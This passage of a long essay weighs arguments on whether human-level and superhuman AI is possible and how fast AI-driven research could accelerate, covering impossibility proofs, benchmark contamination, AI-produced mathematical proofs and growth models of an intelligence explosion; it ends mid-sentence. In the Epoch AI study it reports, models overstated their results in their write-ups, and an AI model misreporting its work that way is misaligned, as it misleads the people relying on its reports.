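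The four arguments raise different probabilities in this product. Evolution's success makes the first premise more likely. The history of computing makes the first and second slightly more likely, since more computing power gives researchers more to work with. Competition and the weakness of attempts so far to stop AI make it less likely that people will decide against building it, though competition doesn't affect whether such a machine is possible. None of this is good evidence for the third premise, which depends on whether each improvement in AI makes the next one easier or harder to find.

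Together, the arguments justify high confidence that people will eventually build superhuman AI if they keep trying. They don't justify certainty, because nobody has ruled out a hidden technical or political obstacle.

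## Could human-level AI be impossible to build?

The arguments that the singularity will eventually arrive all assume that a machine can match human intelligence. In *Why machines will still not rule the world*, Landgrebe and Smith (2026) defend the strongest form of the claim that this is impossible. They argue that computers can only run mathematical models, and that nobody will ever obtain an adequate model of the processes that make people intelligent. They are materialists, so they don't argue that the mind contains anything non-physical.

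### A gamble that grows on average and ruins most players

Landgrebe and Smith think explicit equations can describe some systems but not "complex" ones, which exchange energy with their surroundings, behave differently in different contexts and have no stable set of possible states. They count humans and their environment as complex. Their main formal claim is that complex systems are non-ergodic.

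A process is ergodic if watching one case for a very long time gives the same average as looking at very many cases at once. The molecules in an undisturbed bottle of water are an idealised example, since over time each molecule is equally likely to be anywhere in the bottle. For a non-ergodic process, Landgrebe and Smith borrow a gamble from the physicist Ole Peters. Each round multiplies a player's wealth by 1.5 or by 0.6, with equal chances. The average multiplier across many players is

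(1.5 + 0.6) / 2 = 1.05

so their combined wealth should grow by about 5% a round. But a single player who keeps going will have about as many bad rounds as good ones, and the typical multiplier per round is

√(1.5 × 0.6) ≈ 0.949

which is a loss of about 5%. If everyone starts with $100, the expected average after a hundred rounds is about $13,000, but the typical player has 52 cents and only about one in seven is ahead. A few enormous fortunes pull up the average, so anyone who used it to predict what would happen to one player would usually be badly wrong.

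The connection with AI is the way machines learn. Training looks for the model f that makes the smallest average error on n examples,

(1/n) × Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

where ℓ measures how far the model's output f(xᵢ) is from the right answer yᵢ. This average is a good guide to future errors only if future cases come from the same distribution as the examples. Landgrebe and Smith argue that human behaviour and its surroundings never stop changing in ways the past does not contain, so the two distributions always differ. A model can therefore do very well in training and testing and still have no guarantee of doing well afterwards.

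The gamble gives this conclusion little support, because it is non-ergodic but very easy to model. A player's wealth changes unpredictably, but the multipliers come from the same coin every round, so anyone who watched a few hundred tosses could work out both averages. Landgrebe and Smith warn that such a simple example does not generalise to real complex systems. That is fair, but the gamble still shows that non-ergodicity alone does not make a system impossible to model. Their case therefore depends on a further claim, that intelligent behaviour has too few lasting regularities for a machine to learn what it needs. They accept that large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, have learned mostly correct syntax, so some of the regularities do last.

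Losing a guarantee of success also doesn't make failure certain. An earlier paper, *There is no Artificial General Intelligence* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2019), puts the global climate among the systems that elude mathematical modelling. Meteorologists have no complete model of the atmosphere, but their forecasts for the next few days are good enough to plan around.

### Universal approximation and simulated brains

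Those who think AGI is possible have two theoretical replies. The first is a family of theorems from around 1990, which show that a large enough neural network with a single hidden layer can approximate any continuous function on a bounded domain as closely as desired. If intelligent behaviour is a function from situations to responses, some network can represent it.

Landgrebe and Smith answer that the theorems show that a suitable network exists but don't guarantee that training on finite data will find it. They add that the theorems assume a stable function to approximate and cover only fixed functions on bounded domains, whereas life keeps presenting new kinds of situations. The point about training is correct, so the theorems don't show that AGI is achievable.

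The other reply comes from the physicist David Deutsch, who proposed in 1985 that a universal computer could perfectly simulate every finite physical system. This idea is now known as the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle. The computer has to be a quantum one, since Deutsch showed that a classical computer cannot simulate every such system perfectly. The brain is a finite physical system, so by this principle a computer could simulate it and do whatever it does.

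Landgrebe and Smith object that the principle is an unproven conjecture about physics. They add that a simulation needs the equations governing the brain and its exact starting state. These would have to describe roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles and the surroundings with which the brain constantly exchanges energy and information, and nobody can measure any of this. So they can accept that a brain is computable in principle and still deny that anyone will ever have a model of it to run. Their impossibility claim therefore amounts to saying that the task is endlessly difficult, though no law of nature forbids it.

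This is a strong objection to copying a brain particle by particle, but few people plan to do that. Chalmers's emulation argument, for example, requires only a rough simulation, and how much detail that would need is an open question.

Their last objection is weaker. They say that even an exact simulation of one brain would reproduce only a single path through a non-ergodic process and would be no better at predicting an open environment. But a living person also follows a single path and can't predict the world in general. To be human-level AI, a simulated brain would only need to cope with surprises as well as the original does.

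### Matching the brain without modelling it

The crucial step in the argument is from "we cannot model the whole brain" to "no machine can match its abilities". Landgrebe and Smith support it by pointing out that intelligence requires the whole system to work. Psychiatric illness and intoxicating drugs disturb only part of the brain's activity, yet they badly impair intelligence. This is good evidence that a brain needs its parts, but not that a different kind of machine needs the same ones, just as an electric car runs without the fuel pump that a petrol car needs.

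Go is a counterexample to the general form of the inference. In 2016 a program beat the best human players, although its developers had no model of a Go player's brain. They specified how it would learn, and the program learned its own way of playing. Landgrebe and Smith acknowledged this success in 2019 but thought it had raised expectations too far. They can reply that Go is one of the systems that mathematics handles well, because it has fixed rules and a clear winner. The inference then needs the extra premise that general ability in an open-ended world requires modelling the whole system.

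In 2019 they tried to establish that premise, using human conversation as a test case. They argued that nobody can model dialogue mathematically, that a program therefore cannot master it, and that anything without this ability does not have AGI. They thought machine learning would not help, because conversation varies as much as human culture does, so there could never be enough data, and because people leave much of what they mean unstated. They concluded that fifty years of effort, from the early chatbot ELIZA to Siri and Alexa, had produced nothing close to real dialogue.

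Landgrebe and Smith argued that models trained on data could not be extended to cope with dialogue. Chatbots built on such models now converse fluently on almost any subject, even though their developers still have no mathematical theory of dialogue. This is much more than their argument would lead anyone to expect, though Landgrebe and Smith can still reply that machines have not mastered conversation "in its full generality", their original wording.

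A more general difficulty arises from Landgrebe and Smith's current paper, where they define intelligence as the brain's ability to respond adequately to non-ergodic processes without preparation. This means at least one physical system copes with an unpredictable world without a complete mathematical model of the world or of itself, and evolution produced that system without such a model. Landgrebe and Smith would say that a computer, unlike a brain, has only its models to work with. But its programmers only have to write a procedure for learning and acting, and the paper contains no proof that every such procedure must fall short.

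Searle's best-known argument is about understanding. He imagined a man who knows no Chinese sitting in a room and following written rules for manipulating Chinese characters, so well that people outside take his answers for a native speaker's. Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding. Even if he was right, the man's answers would still be good, which is all that Chalmers's behavioural measure of intelligence requires. Landgrebe and Smith set consciousness aside and claim to go a step further than Searle. They deny that a machine could produce the behaviour at all, so only their claim matters for a forecast of what machines will be able to do.

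### Is human-like behaviour too hard to learn?

van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, take nearly the opposite route. They grant that human thought is a form of computation, so that a program with human abilities is possible in principle. Then they set out to prove that finding such a program by learning from data is computationally intractable, meaning that the time and data required grow out of all proportion as situations become more complex.

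They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who has every advantage. She can draw as many examples as she likes of situations and of how people behave in them, without errors or bias, and she can use any learning method, including those nobody has invented yet. Her target is also very low. Out of all possible behaviours B, some set Bₛ is human-like in situation s, so a random guess is right with probability |Bₛ|/|B|. Her program A only has to satisfy

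Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ|/|B| + ε(n)

where n measures how complex the situations are and ε(n) is a margin that may shrink as n grows, but no faster than some fixed power of 1/n. If 5 out of 100 behaviours were human-like, for instance, she would have to beat 5% by a little. She doesn't even have to succeed every time, only with a probability that isn't negligible.

The proof works by contradiction. Computer scientists already knew that a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance has no efficient solution. The task is to determine whether a small, efficient program predicts a source of data perfectly or no small program predicts it noticeably better than a coin toss, given a promise that one of these is true. Suppose Dr Ingenia had an efficient learning method. She could run it on the data several times, test the resulting programs on fresh examples and keep the best one. If it beat chance, a perfect program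 must exist, and if it didn't, there almost certainly isn't one. Her method would solve Perfect-vs-Chance efficiently, so she can't have such a method.

van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI system built in the next few decades will be a "decoy", which may look human in casual tests but deviates from human behaviour in exponentially many situations. They also think the theorem refutes claims that AGI is inevitable and close, because nobody can promise that a search will succeed in practice without an efficient way of conducting it.

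Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, found the proof's weak point in how it defines the data. In the informal description, the data are examples of human behaviour, but the proof allows them to come from any distribution that a computer can efficiently sample. The proof therefore shows that no method can efficiently learn every such distribution, which computer scientists had known in essence since the 1980s. It leaves open whether a method could efficiently learn human behaviour.

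He illustrates the problem with ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Every step of the proof still holds if "human behaviour" is replaced with "ImageNet labels", yet neural networks learned to classify those photographs in 2012. The proof would even rule out learning to tell dark images from bright ones. Since both tasks can be learned, something must be wrong with the argument.

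The theorem doesn't account for structure in real data. Human chess moves obey the rules of chess, and photographs contain edges that form shapes that form objects. A learner inclined to look for the right kind of pattern, which researchers call having a suitable inductive bias, can succeed where a blind search would take far too long. Some data are unlearnable, such as the output of good encryption, but nobody has shown that ordinary human behaviour resembles this. Van Rooij and colleagues made Dr Ingenia's job easier in several ways, but by allowing any data at all they may have made it much harder in another. Her advantages therefore don't make the theorem a lower bound on the difficulty of the real task, as they believed.

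Guerzhoy does not claim to have shown that human behaviour is learnable, and he agrees that nobody has proved AGI inevitable. Repairing the theorem would require a precise mathematical description of human behaviour and a proof that no available inductive bias fits it. Children learn to behave like the people around them from few examples, presumably because evolution gave them suitable biases, and this is a reason to doubt that anyone will find such a proof.

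Even a repaired theorem would be weaker than it seems. It concerns human-like AI, and a machine could be better than people at science, business and war while behaving quite unlike them. Some of the hard problems in the family that the theorem relies on are also less hopeless than theorists had assumed. In October 2026, OpenAI's models disproved the exponential time hypothesis, a long-accepted conjecture that the time needed to solve a certain standard logic problem in that family must grow exponentially with the problem's size. 杨 (2026) reported the result in *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题* for the Chinese news site DoNews. The disproof does not make these problems easy, and researchers still have to find the faster algorithms.

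### Benchmarks and leaked answers

If the theoretical arguments don't settle the matter, what machines can already do is important evidence. When Phan and colleagues published *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), a set of very hard questions from many academic disciplines, the best model answered 8% correctly. Anthropic reported a score of 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026). The newer model could use tools, which probably accounts for some of the rise.

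Landgrebe and Smith don't trust such scores. Developers train their models on much of the web, where test questions and answers often end up, so a high score may reflect memory. The two cite an experiment in which researchers hid a wrong option in multiple-choice questions, and some commercial models could guess the missing text. This is hard to explain unless the models had seen the questions before. Landgrebe and Smith also cite researchers who reviewed 55 studies and found no method that reliably detects every kind of contamination.

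Their main example is SWE-bench, a collection of 2,294 real software problems from public code repositories. The best models were scoring near 80% on SWE-bench Verified, a subset that people had checked, when OpenAI announced in February 2026 that it would stop reporting results on that subset. According to Landgrebe and Smith, OpenAI's staff had audited 138 problems that a strong model failed to solve consistently and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Some tests rejected working programs. The staff also found that leading models from several companies could reproduce some official solutions from memory.

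Leaked solutions inflate a model's score, but tests that reject correct work lower it, so the audit is stronger evidence that the benchmark is unreliable than that it overstates the models' ability. A newer test, SWE-bench Pro, draws partly on private code that models can't have seen. Leading models at first scored only about 23% on it, against more than 70% for comparable models on the older test. Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that its tasks are also longer and harder, so the two scores don't show how much of the gap comes from leaks.

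They conclude that the audits weaken the evidence for general intelligence but don't show that it is impossible. They also accept that models continue to improve, though more modestly, on tests designed to resist contamination. Some of the same doubts apply to *Humanity's Last Exam*, because most of its questions have been public since 2025.

### Proofs that nobody had written

If a machine solves an open problem in mathematics, and no earlier solution exists, it cannot have copied the answer from its training data, as it could with a test question whose answer had leaked.

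The condition about earlier solutions matters. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive announced that the company's GPT-5 model had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. According to a TechCrunch report that AIChief republished, the model had found solutions already in the literature. Seven months later an OpenAI model did produce a new result, disproving a conjecture Erdős made in 1946 about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Outside mathematicians checked the argument. OpenAI had not trained this general-purpose model specifically for mathematics or aimed it at this problem in particular.

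Larger results followed on 18 October, when OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, which the mathematician Christopher Sogge proposed in 1991. It implies that waves can focus very sharply only for short periods. Mathematicians had proved the two-dimensional case in 2019. The models proved the conjecture in every dimension, which also settled two other central conjectures of mathematical analysis, the Kakeya conjecture and Stein's restriction conjecture. 杨 reported that the key was an auxiliary equation the models constructed for the proof. A day later OpenAI had the proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step.

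On 20 November the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics. Bernhard Riemann proposed it in 1859, and it tightly limits how far the number of primes below any given point can differ from a simple estimate. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reports that a research version of Claude had tried and failed to prove it in August, though it improved a longstanding partial result. The November proof is 17 million lines of Lean, which is probably more Lean code than people have ever written, according to Williams (2026) in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*.

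Lean checks whether each step of a proof follows from the definitions and earlier results, but people still have to confirm that the theorem in the code is the one they care about (Yates, 2026, *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*). Independent mathematicians ran the AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis through several checkers, and within a day two organisations that maintain Lean and its library had endorsed it as a proof of the classical conjecture (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026, *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks*).

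Leaked answers can't explain any of this. In a paper dated 9 October, Landgrebe and Smith predicted that machines would fail to cope with "token sequences that are absent from their training material". Those 17 million lines were such sequences, since nobody had written them before. Every human proof also combines familiar steps in a new way, which weakens the possible defence that only the combination of steps is new here.

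People may deserve some of the credit for other results. Alpöge guided the search from a simpler setting towards one where two ideas might work together, and he credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. In September OpenAI's model proved that the Navier-Stokes equations for fluid flow can break down, with speeds becoming infinite. Scientific American reported that the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster alleged OpenAI took up the problem after learning of a method that he and Alpöge were using on a related one. OpenAI denied it. These cases are therefore weaker evidence that machines can do research alone than the unit-distance result is, but they are still evidence of original work, since mathematicians also build on one another's methods.

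The discoveries also come from more than one area of mathematics. In early October OpenAI released results on 372 open problems, out of about 4,000 that it had posed to its model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the company counted 63% of the 372 as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. OpenAI soon withdrew three of the proofs. Only 21% of the results were counterexamples, which a machine might find by trying many cases, and most of the others were general proofs. The model made no reported progress on about nine in ten of the problems it was given, but mathematicians hadn't solved those either.

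### What mathematics leaves open

Mathematics suits machines unusually well because its rules never change and a program such as Lean can immediately check whether a finished argument is valid. Landgrebe and Smith could therefore treat it like Go, as a closed world that has little in common with running a company or calming a frightened patient. They note that language models are very effective at writing software when people review the output carefully, but that unreviewed code has often led to outages. Lean does most of the reviewing in mathematics, but nobody has a comparable checker for a diplomatic strategy or for whether a research idea is worth pursuing.

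If mathematics counts as a closed domain, however, as this defence holds, then a large share of science and engineering may count as closed too. The rules of mathematics are fixed, but they don't tell anyone which approach will work on a 167-year-old problem, and people have long regarded finding one that does as a high point of human intelligence. A machine that excelled only in closed domains might not meet a strict definition of AGI, but it could still design drugs, weapons and computer chips.

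*What General Intelligence Requires* (Bakshi, 2026) makes a more moderate case against generalising from one kind of success. Bakshi, a lawyer in New Delhi, lists 23 requirements for general intelligence, such as a connection between symbols and the things they stand for, and argues that progress on one need not carry over to the others. For example, the older model GPT-4 matched or beat humans on most of a standard set of tests of understanding other people's beliefs, but other researchers found that models did much worse on reworded versions of the questions. Bakshi concludes only that making models larger will not be enough by itself, which supports the difficulty claim but leaves AGI possible. Bakshi also acknowledges that, because humans are the only known example of general intelligence, it is hard to know which of the listed human features any general intelligence would need.

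Physical skill is another gap. Landgrebe and Smith argue that much practical intelligence is unconscious, so nobody could ever collect the data to train a machine in it. Proofs about prime numbers don't refute that argument. But a robot that practises a movement produces its own data, much as a child does, without anyone having to put the skill into words.

The less likely the proofs would be if human-level AI were impossible, the more they should lower someone's credence in the impossibility claim. Suppose a person gave the claim 20% before 2026, or odds of 1 to 4. If they think machines would be five times less likely to produce such proofs if human-level AI were impossible, the odds fall to 1 to 20, or about 5%. If they think mathematics is so unlike everything else that the proofs were equally likely either way, they should stay at 20%. They would then need to say which abilities they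 expect machines never to acquire, so that later evidence could count for or against the claim.

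## Does progress get harder faster than AI can speed it up?

Someone can accept that human-level AI is possible and still think it is a very long way off, on the grounds that each advance makes the next one harder to find. Good's intelligence explosion requires each advance to make the next one easier. Both effects are probably real, so the dispute is about which is stronger. For decades people could judge this only from the history of other fields. Measurements from inside AI companies are now available too, although the companies keep much of the detail secret.

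### The complexity brake

Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and his colleague Mark Greaves argued in 2011 that progress towards human-level AI would slow down. Their article for *MIT Technology Review*, "The Singularity Isn't Near", responded to Kurzweil, who expected accelerating progress to bring the singularity by about 2045. They said faster hardware is not enough, because somebody also has to write the software. According to AI Impacts' summary, *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near*, they saw three ways to get that software: understand the brain in scientific detail, duplicate a brain, or create something equivalent from scratch.

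Allen and Greaves thought that scientists had barely begun to understand the brain and would have to speed up enormously to finish by 2045. They expected progress to slow instead, because the further researchers get into a natural system, the more specialised knowledge they need and the more complicated their theories become. They called this the "complexity brake" and didn't think that duplicating a brain would avoid it. Similarly, they argued, a complete diagram of a bird's anatomy is not enough to simulate its flight, because one also has to know how the parts work together. Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity* also makes the comparison with birds.

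Kurzweil replied in *Kurzweil Responds* (2011), complaining that Allen had cited only a 2001 essay and ignored the arguments in Kurzweil's books. He also argued that the brain's design is simpler than the brain looks, because the instructions for building it have to fit into the genome. He estimated that the genome would compress to about 50 million bytes, smaller than many software products, and that roughly half of that concerns the brain. The rest of what an adult brain contains, he argued, comes from experience, which machines can also learn from.

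The size of the genome suggests that the recipe for a brain is fairly short, but a short recipe can still be very hard to find, just as the combination of a safe is. Kurzweil's argument about learning was stronger. The models that solved famous mathematical problems in 2026 learned from data, and their developers neither understood the brain in detail nor copied one. The brake on neuroscience therefore did little to slow AI. But the argument also has a more general form that doesn't depend on the brain, which is that any field becomes harder to advance as it matures.

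### Harder ideas and more effort

The philosopher David Thorstad defends the general form of this argument in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024). He grants for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence, but doubts that they would then improve themselves very fast for very long. The claim that they would is extraordinary, he argues, and needs extraordinary evidence. In one of Bostrom's models, for instance, machine intelligence takes 7.5 months to double, reaches a thousand times its original level little more than ten months later, and becomes infinite at 18 months.

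Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks. The first fish are easy to catch, but the rest are warier and live deeper. A billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty approved drugs in the United States in the 1950s but fewer than one in the 2000s. Between 1971 and 1991, rich countries raised their spending on agricultural research by over 60%, yet growth in crop yields dropped by 15%.

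The economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb measured the effect more widely in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). They found that research productivity, the progress that a fixed amount of research produces, has halved about every 13 years across the US economy. Thorstad cites their result for computer chips, where research productivity fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014, halving about every ten years. He doesn't expect AI researchers to escape the problem, because even better researchers would have fewer easy discoveries left to make.

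But falling productivity doesn't have to slow progress. Chip capacity kept doubling about every two years throughout that period because the industry increased its effort about eighteenfold. In an intelligence explosion, the extra effort would come from the AI systems themselves, and the outcome depends on whether they add effort faster than the remaining ideas get harder to find.

On this test, Thorstad's chip example supports the other side. From 1971 to 2014, chip capacity doubled 21 to 22 times while research effort doubled only about four times, so each doubling of effort brought roughly five doublings of capacity. If chips could have done the research, and twice as many transistors had done twice as much of it, progress would have accelerated dramatically. For the economy as a whole, however, Bloom and colleagues' estimates imply that each doubling of research effort brings only about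 a third of a doubling in productivity. People who argue from history therefore need to explain why AI research should resemble one field and not another.

### A model of the race

A simple equation can describe this race between effort and difficulty. Let A be the capability of AI systems and R the amount of research effort. Suppose capability grows at the rate

dA/dt = R^λ × A^(1−β)

The exponent λ measures how much extra effort helps. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast, and if they duplicate one another's work it is lower. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If AI does all the research, effort grows along with capability, so A can take the place of R. The equation becomes

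dA/dt = A^k, where k = 1 + λ − β

When k is 1, the extra effort exactly makes up for the harder ideas, and capability grows by a constant percentage. When k is above 1 growth accelerates, and when k is below 1 the percentage growth rate falls. Starting from A = 1, the solution for k = 1 is e^t, and for any other k it is

A(t) = (1 + (1 − k)t)^(1/(1 − k))

The values below show how capability grows in three cases. The unit of time is arbitrary.

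| Time | k = 0.8 | k = 1 | k = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2.5 | 2.7 | 3.1 |
| 2 | 5.4 | 7.4 | 12.9 |
| 3 | 10.5 | 20.1 | 97.7 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 54.6 | 3,125 |
| 5 | 32 | 148 | Infinite |

With k = 1.2, each doubling takes about 13% less time than the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into five units of time. With k = 0.8, each doubling takes about 15% longer than the one before. A fairly small change in k can therefore turn an explosion into a gradual slowdown. At time 1, however, the three columns are still so close that ordinary measurement errors could hide the difference.

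No real quantity becomes infinite, so k can't stay above 1 forever. Thorstad cites a 1960 model in which the world's population, whose growth was accelerating at the time, would have become infinite by 2026. Growth slowed instead, and the United Nations has projected a peak of around 11 billion. He expects AI to run into limits too. Transistors are only about ten atoms across, chips overheat if engineers push too much energy through them, and a new chip factory costs billions of dollars. These are good reasons to expect an intelligence explosion to end, but they don't show whether it would end before or after AI reached superintelligence.

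Published estimates of the balance vary widely. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) measures it with r, the number of times AI software doubles in performance for each doubling of the research that has gone into it. In the notation above, r is λ divided by β, so r exceeds 1 exactly when k does. In a companion paper, Davidson and Tom Houlden used a range of 0.4 to 3.6 for r, with a central value of 1.2. If λ is 1, k then ranges from −0.5 to 1.7, with a central value of 1.17. Researchers at Epoch AI, a group that studies trends in AI, put r at about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish.

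Ramez Naam, a futurist and science-fiction writer, once suggested that the difficulty of creating a mind might rise with the square of its intelligence, so a mind twice as intelligent would take four times the work. That would make β equal to 2 and k equal to 0, so capability would grow by the same amount each year and never accelerate. Naam offered the square as an illustration and had no measurements to support it. Naam makes the sceptical case again in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026).

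The value of k also depends on how one measures capability. Thorstad argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than computing power, since exponential increases in computing have brought only linear gains in chess and Go ratings, protein folding and weather prediction. The best circuits have about 33 million times as many transistors as in 1972, and few people would say that computers are 33 million times more intelligent. But chess ratings are logarithmic. A 400-point lead means expected odds of about ten to one at any level, so a linear rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds of beating a fixed opponent. For an intelligence explosion, the relevant measure is how much useful research a system does, and chess provides no evidence about that.

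### Experiments and computing power

The equation assumes that research effort rises in step with capability, but thinking is only part of research. Thorstad points out that the slowest step limits how fast a process can go. If engineers make nine-tenths of the work instantaneous and leave the rest unchanged, the whole process becomes only ten times as fast. In AI research, the remaining tenth might be training runs that take months or the construction of chip factories.

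Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, worked out what these limits mean for AI companies. Models improve partly because companies train them with more computing power and partly because researchers find better algorithms. AI researchers speed up only the algorithms, which would have to improve about two to three times as fast for overall progress to be twice as fast. AI researchers also need computers to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour and experiments matter equally, which makes the pace of discovery proportional to the square root of labour. Doubling the pace of overall progress would then take about four to nine times as much labour. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so Cotra thinks maintaining the doubled pace now takes perhaps ten times as much labour.

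The same assumption has a large effect on k. If the number of experiments stayed fixed while AI labour grew, λ would fall by half. That would lower Davidson and Houlden's central value of k from 1.17 to 0.67, and progress would slow down instead of accelerating explosively. In practice, companies keep buying computers, and better researchers may learn more from each experiment. How far ingenuity can replace computing power is therefore one of the main questions in the dispute.

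### More scale or new ideas?

AI systems might also be able to supply only one kind of labour. Sarma and colleagues list the limits of current methods among the main disagreements between forecasters. The scaling camp believes that larger models, more data and longer training can produce human-level AI without a fundamentally new idea. Their best evidence is a set of "scaling laws", under which a model's errors in predicting text fall steadily as training grows. In the best-known version, by Jared Kaplan and colleagues (2020), ten times as much computing reduces the error measure by only about a tenth. Thorstad sees this as diminishing returns. But the measure is an average over all text, and small reductions in it have often come with large gains in what models can do.

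Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, thinks language models are the wrong route to human-level AI. He argues that human-level AI needs a "world model", which lets it predict how its surroundings will respond to its actions. In late 2025 he left Meta to found AMI Labs, a company that works on this approach. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wrote in 2022 that deep learning, the method behind today's models, was "hitting a wall", and that developers would have to combine it with symbolic systems, which follow explicit rules. Progress since then is strong evidence against his claim that deep learning was stalling. It is weaker evidence against his claim that symbolic systems are needed, because Claude wrote its proof of the Riemann hypothesis in Lean, a symbolic system of this kind.

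The AI researcher Nathan Lambert, a more recent sceptic, accepts most of what the enthusiasts say about coding. He expects models to become superhuman within a few years at the engineering needed to run huge clusters of chips. But in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, Lambert (2026) doubts that this will make the models very different in kind. He expects that as experiments become easier, good ideas will matter more than good execution.

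The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel changed his mind in the opposite direction. Earlier in 2026, he thought superintelligence was most of a decade away. By November, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), he thought AI might be only months, and at most a couple of years, from matching the best human AI researchers. One of his reasons is how quickly AI has improved in fields with checkable answers, such as mathematics. AI research is partly like this, since researchers can train a model and measure the result. But a large training run is a slow and expensive way to check an idea, whereas the proof checker Lean can check a proof without training a model.

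Epoch AI tested the disputed ability directly in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026). It asked two models to come up with something as good as a recent human-invented training method they had never seen. The models ran experiments costing thousands of dollars. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the human method, so their results are poor evidence that AI can invent such methods.

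In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents two research questions that human researchers had already answered in unpublished work. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but those researchers rejected both results. This fits Lambert's view that AI does engineering well but lacks research judgement.

Both studies suggest that k is below 1, at least for now. If AI supplies engineering but few good ideas, ideas become the bottleneck, and more engineering adds little. However, the studies cover only three research problems. They also measure what particular models could do at one time, whereas k depends on how much more research a system does as it improves. A model that recovers 15% of a gain is of limited use for invention, but a successor that recovered 60% would be strong evidence for a high k.

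### Are AI companies already speeding up?

People have often misjudged how much AI helps them. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, ran a trial in early 2025 in which experienced software developers took 19% longer when they could use AI, although they felt faster (*Progress Report*, 2025). Newer models seem to speed developers up, according to METR (2026), but the trial method has become unreliable, partly because fewer developers are willing to work without AI.

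METR also measures a model's time horizon, the length of the tasks, in human working time, that the model completes about half of the time. The horizon used to double every seven months or so. After METR revised its tests in early 2026, the post *METR Time Horizons* put recent growth at about tenfold a year, or a doubling every three and a half months. We would expect growth to speed up as capability rises if k were above 1, but the post attributes the speedup to companies having begun to spend much more on reinforcement learning. Progress will probably slow once this takes up a large share of their computing budget.

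Understanding AI also pointed out that Claude Opus 4.6 could solve some of METR's hardest tasks, which made it difficult to tell how much more the model could do. Part of the apparent acceleration could be a statistical artefact.

In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), Epoch AI looked for acceleration in four measures of capability. It fitted straight lines and various curves to past data, then checked which best predicted results it had held back. It found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the measures, but the cause was the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. People can raise the pace by inventing a better method even if AI contributes nothing to research, so this result is compatible with any value of k.

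METR therefore looked for the cause inside a company, and its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most important evidence so far. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks. They examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use, and interviewed about fifteen employees. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

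The published evidence centres on AECI, Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many tests into one score. From October 2025, the score rose 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and the figure fell to 1.4 when METR included models from other developers. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the change. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

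Outsiders can't check the most important parts of this evidence. Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative, because publishing it might help other developers. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the redactions include the analysis of bottlenecks. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors.) He adds that someone who looked only at public models could see a single jump, at Claude Mythos, and otherwise no change in pace. Much of the evidence also concerns tasks with clear answers, where AI performs best.

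But there is little sign that Anthropic was exaggerating in public, because it had earlier published a more cautious account than its own figures suggested. In a public report that August, the company acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI but said that it had not yet reached twofold. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version called a factor of two plausible, and that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of its leading indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) adds that the models Anthropic had in July may already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

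The result surprised even people who had expected fast progress. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), who work with the AI Futures Project, interpret METR's figures as a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. Less than three months earlier, the most aggressive version of their model had put the probability of a speed-up that large by November at under 4%. In a review from earlier in the year, *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd had concluded that it was too early to tell, because one strong model might simply have had an unusually large training run.

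The growth equation shows what a 1.7-fold speed-up might mean. Dividing dA/dt by A gives a growth rate of A^(k−1). If this rate rose 1.7-fold while capability rose tenfold, then

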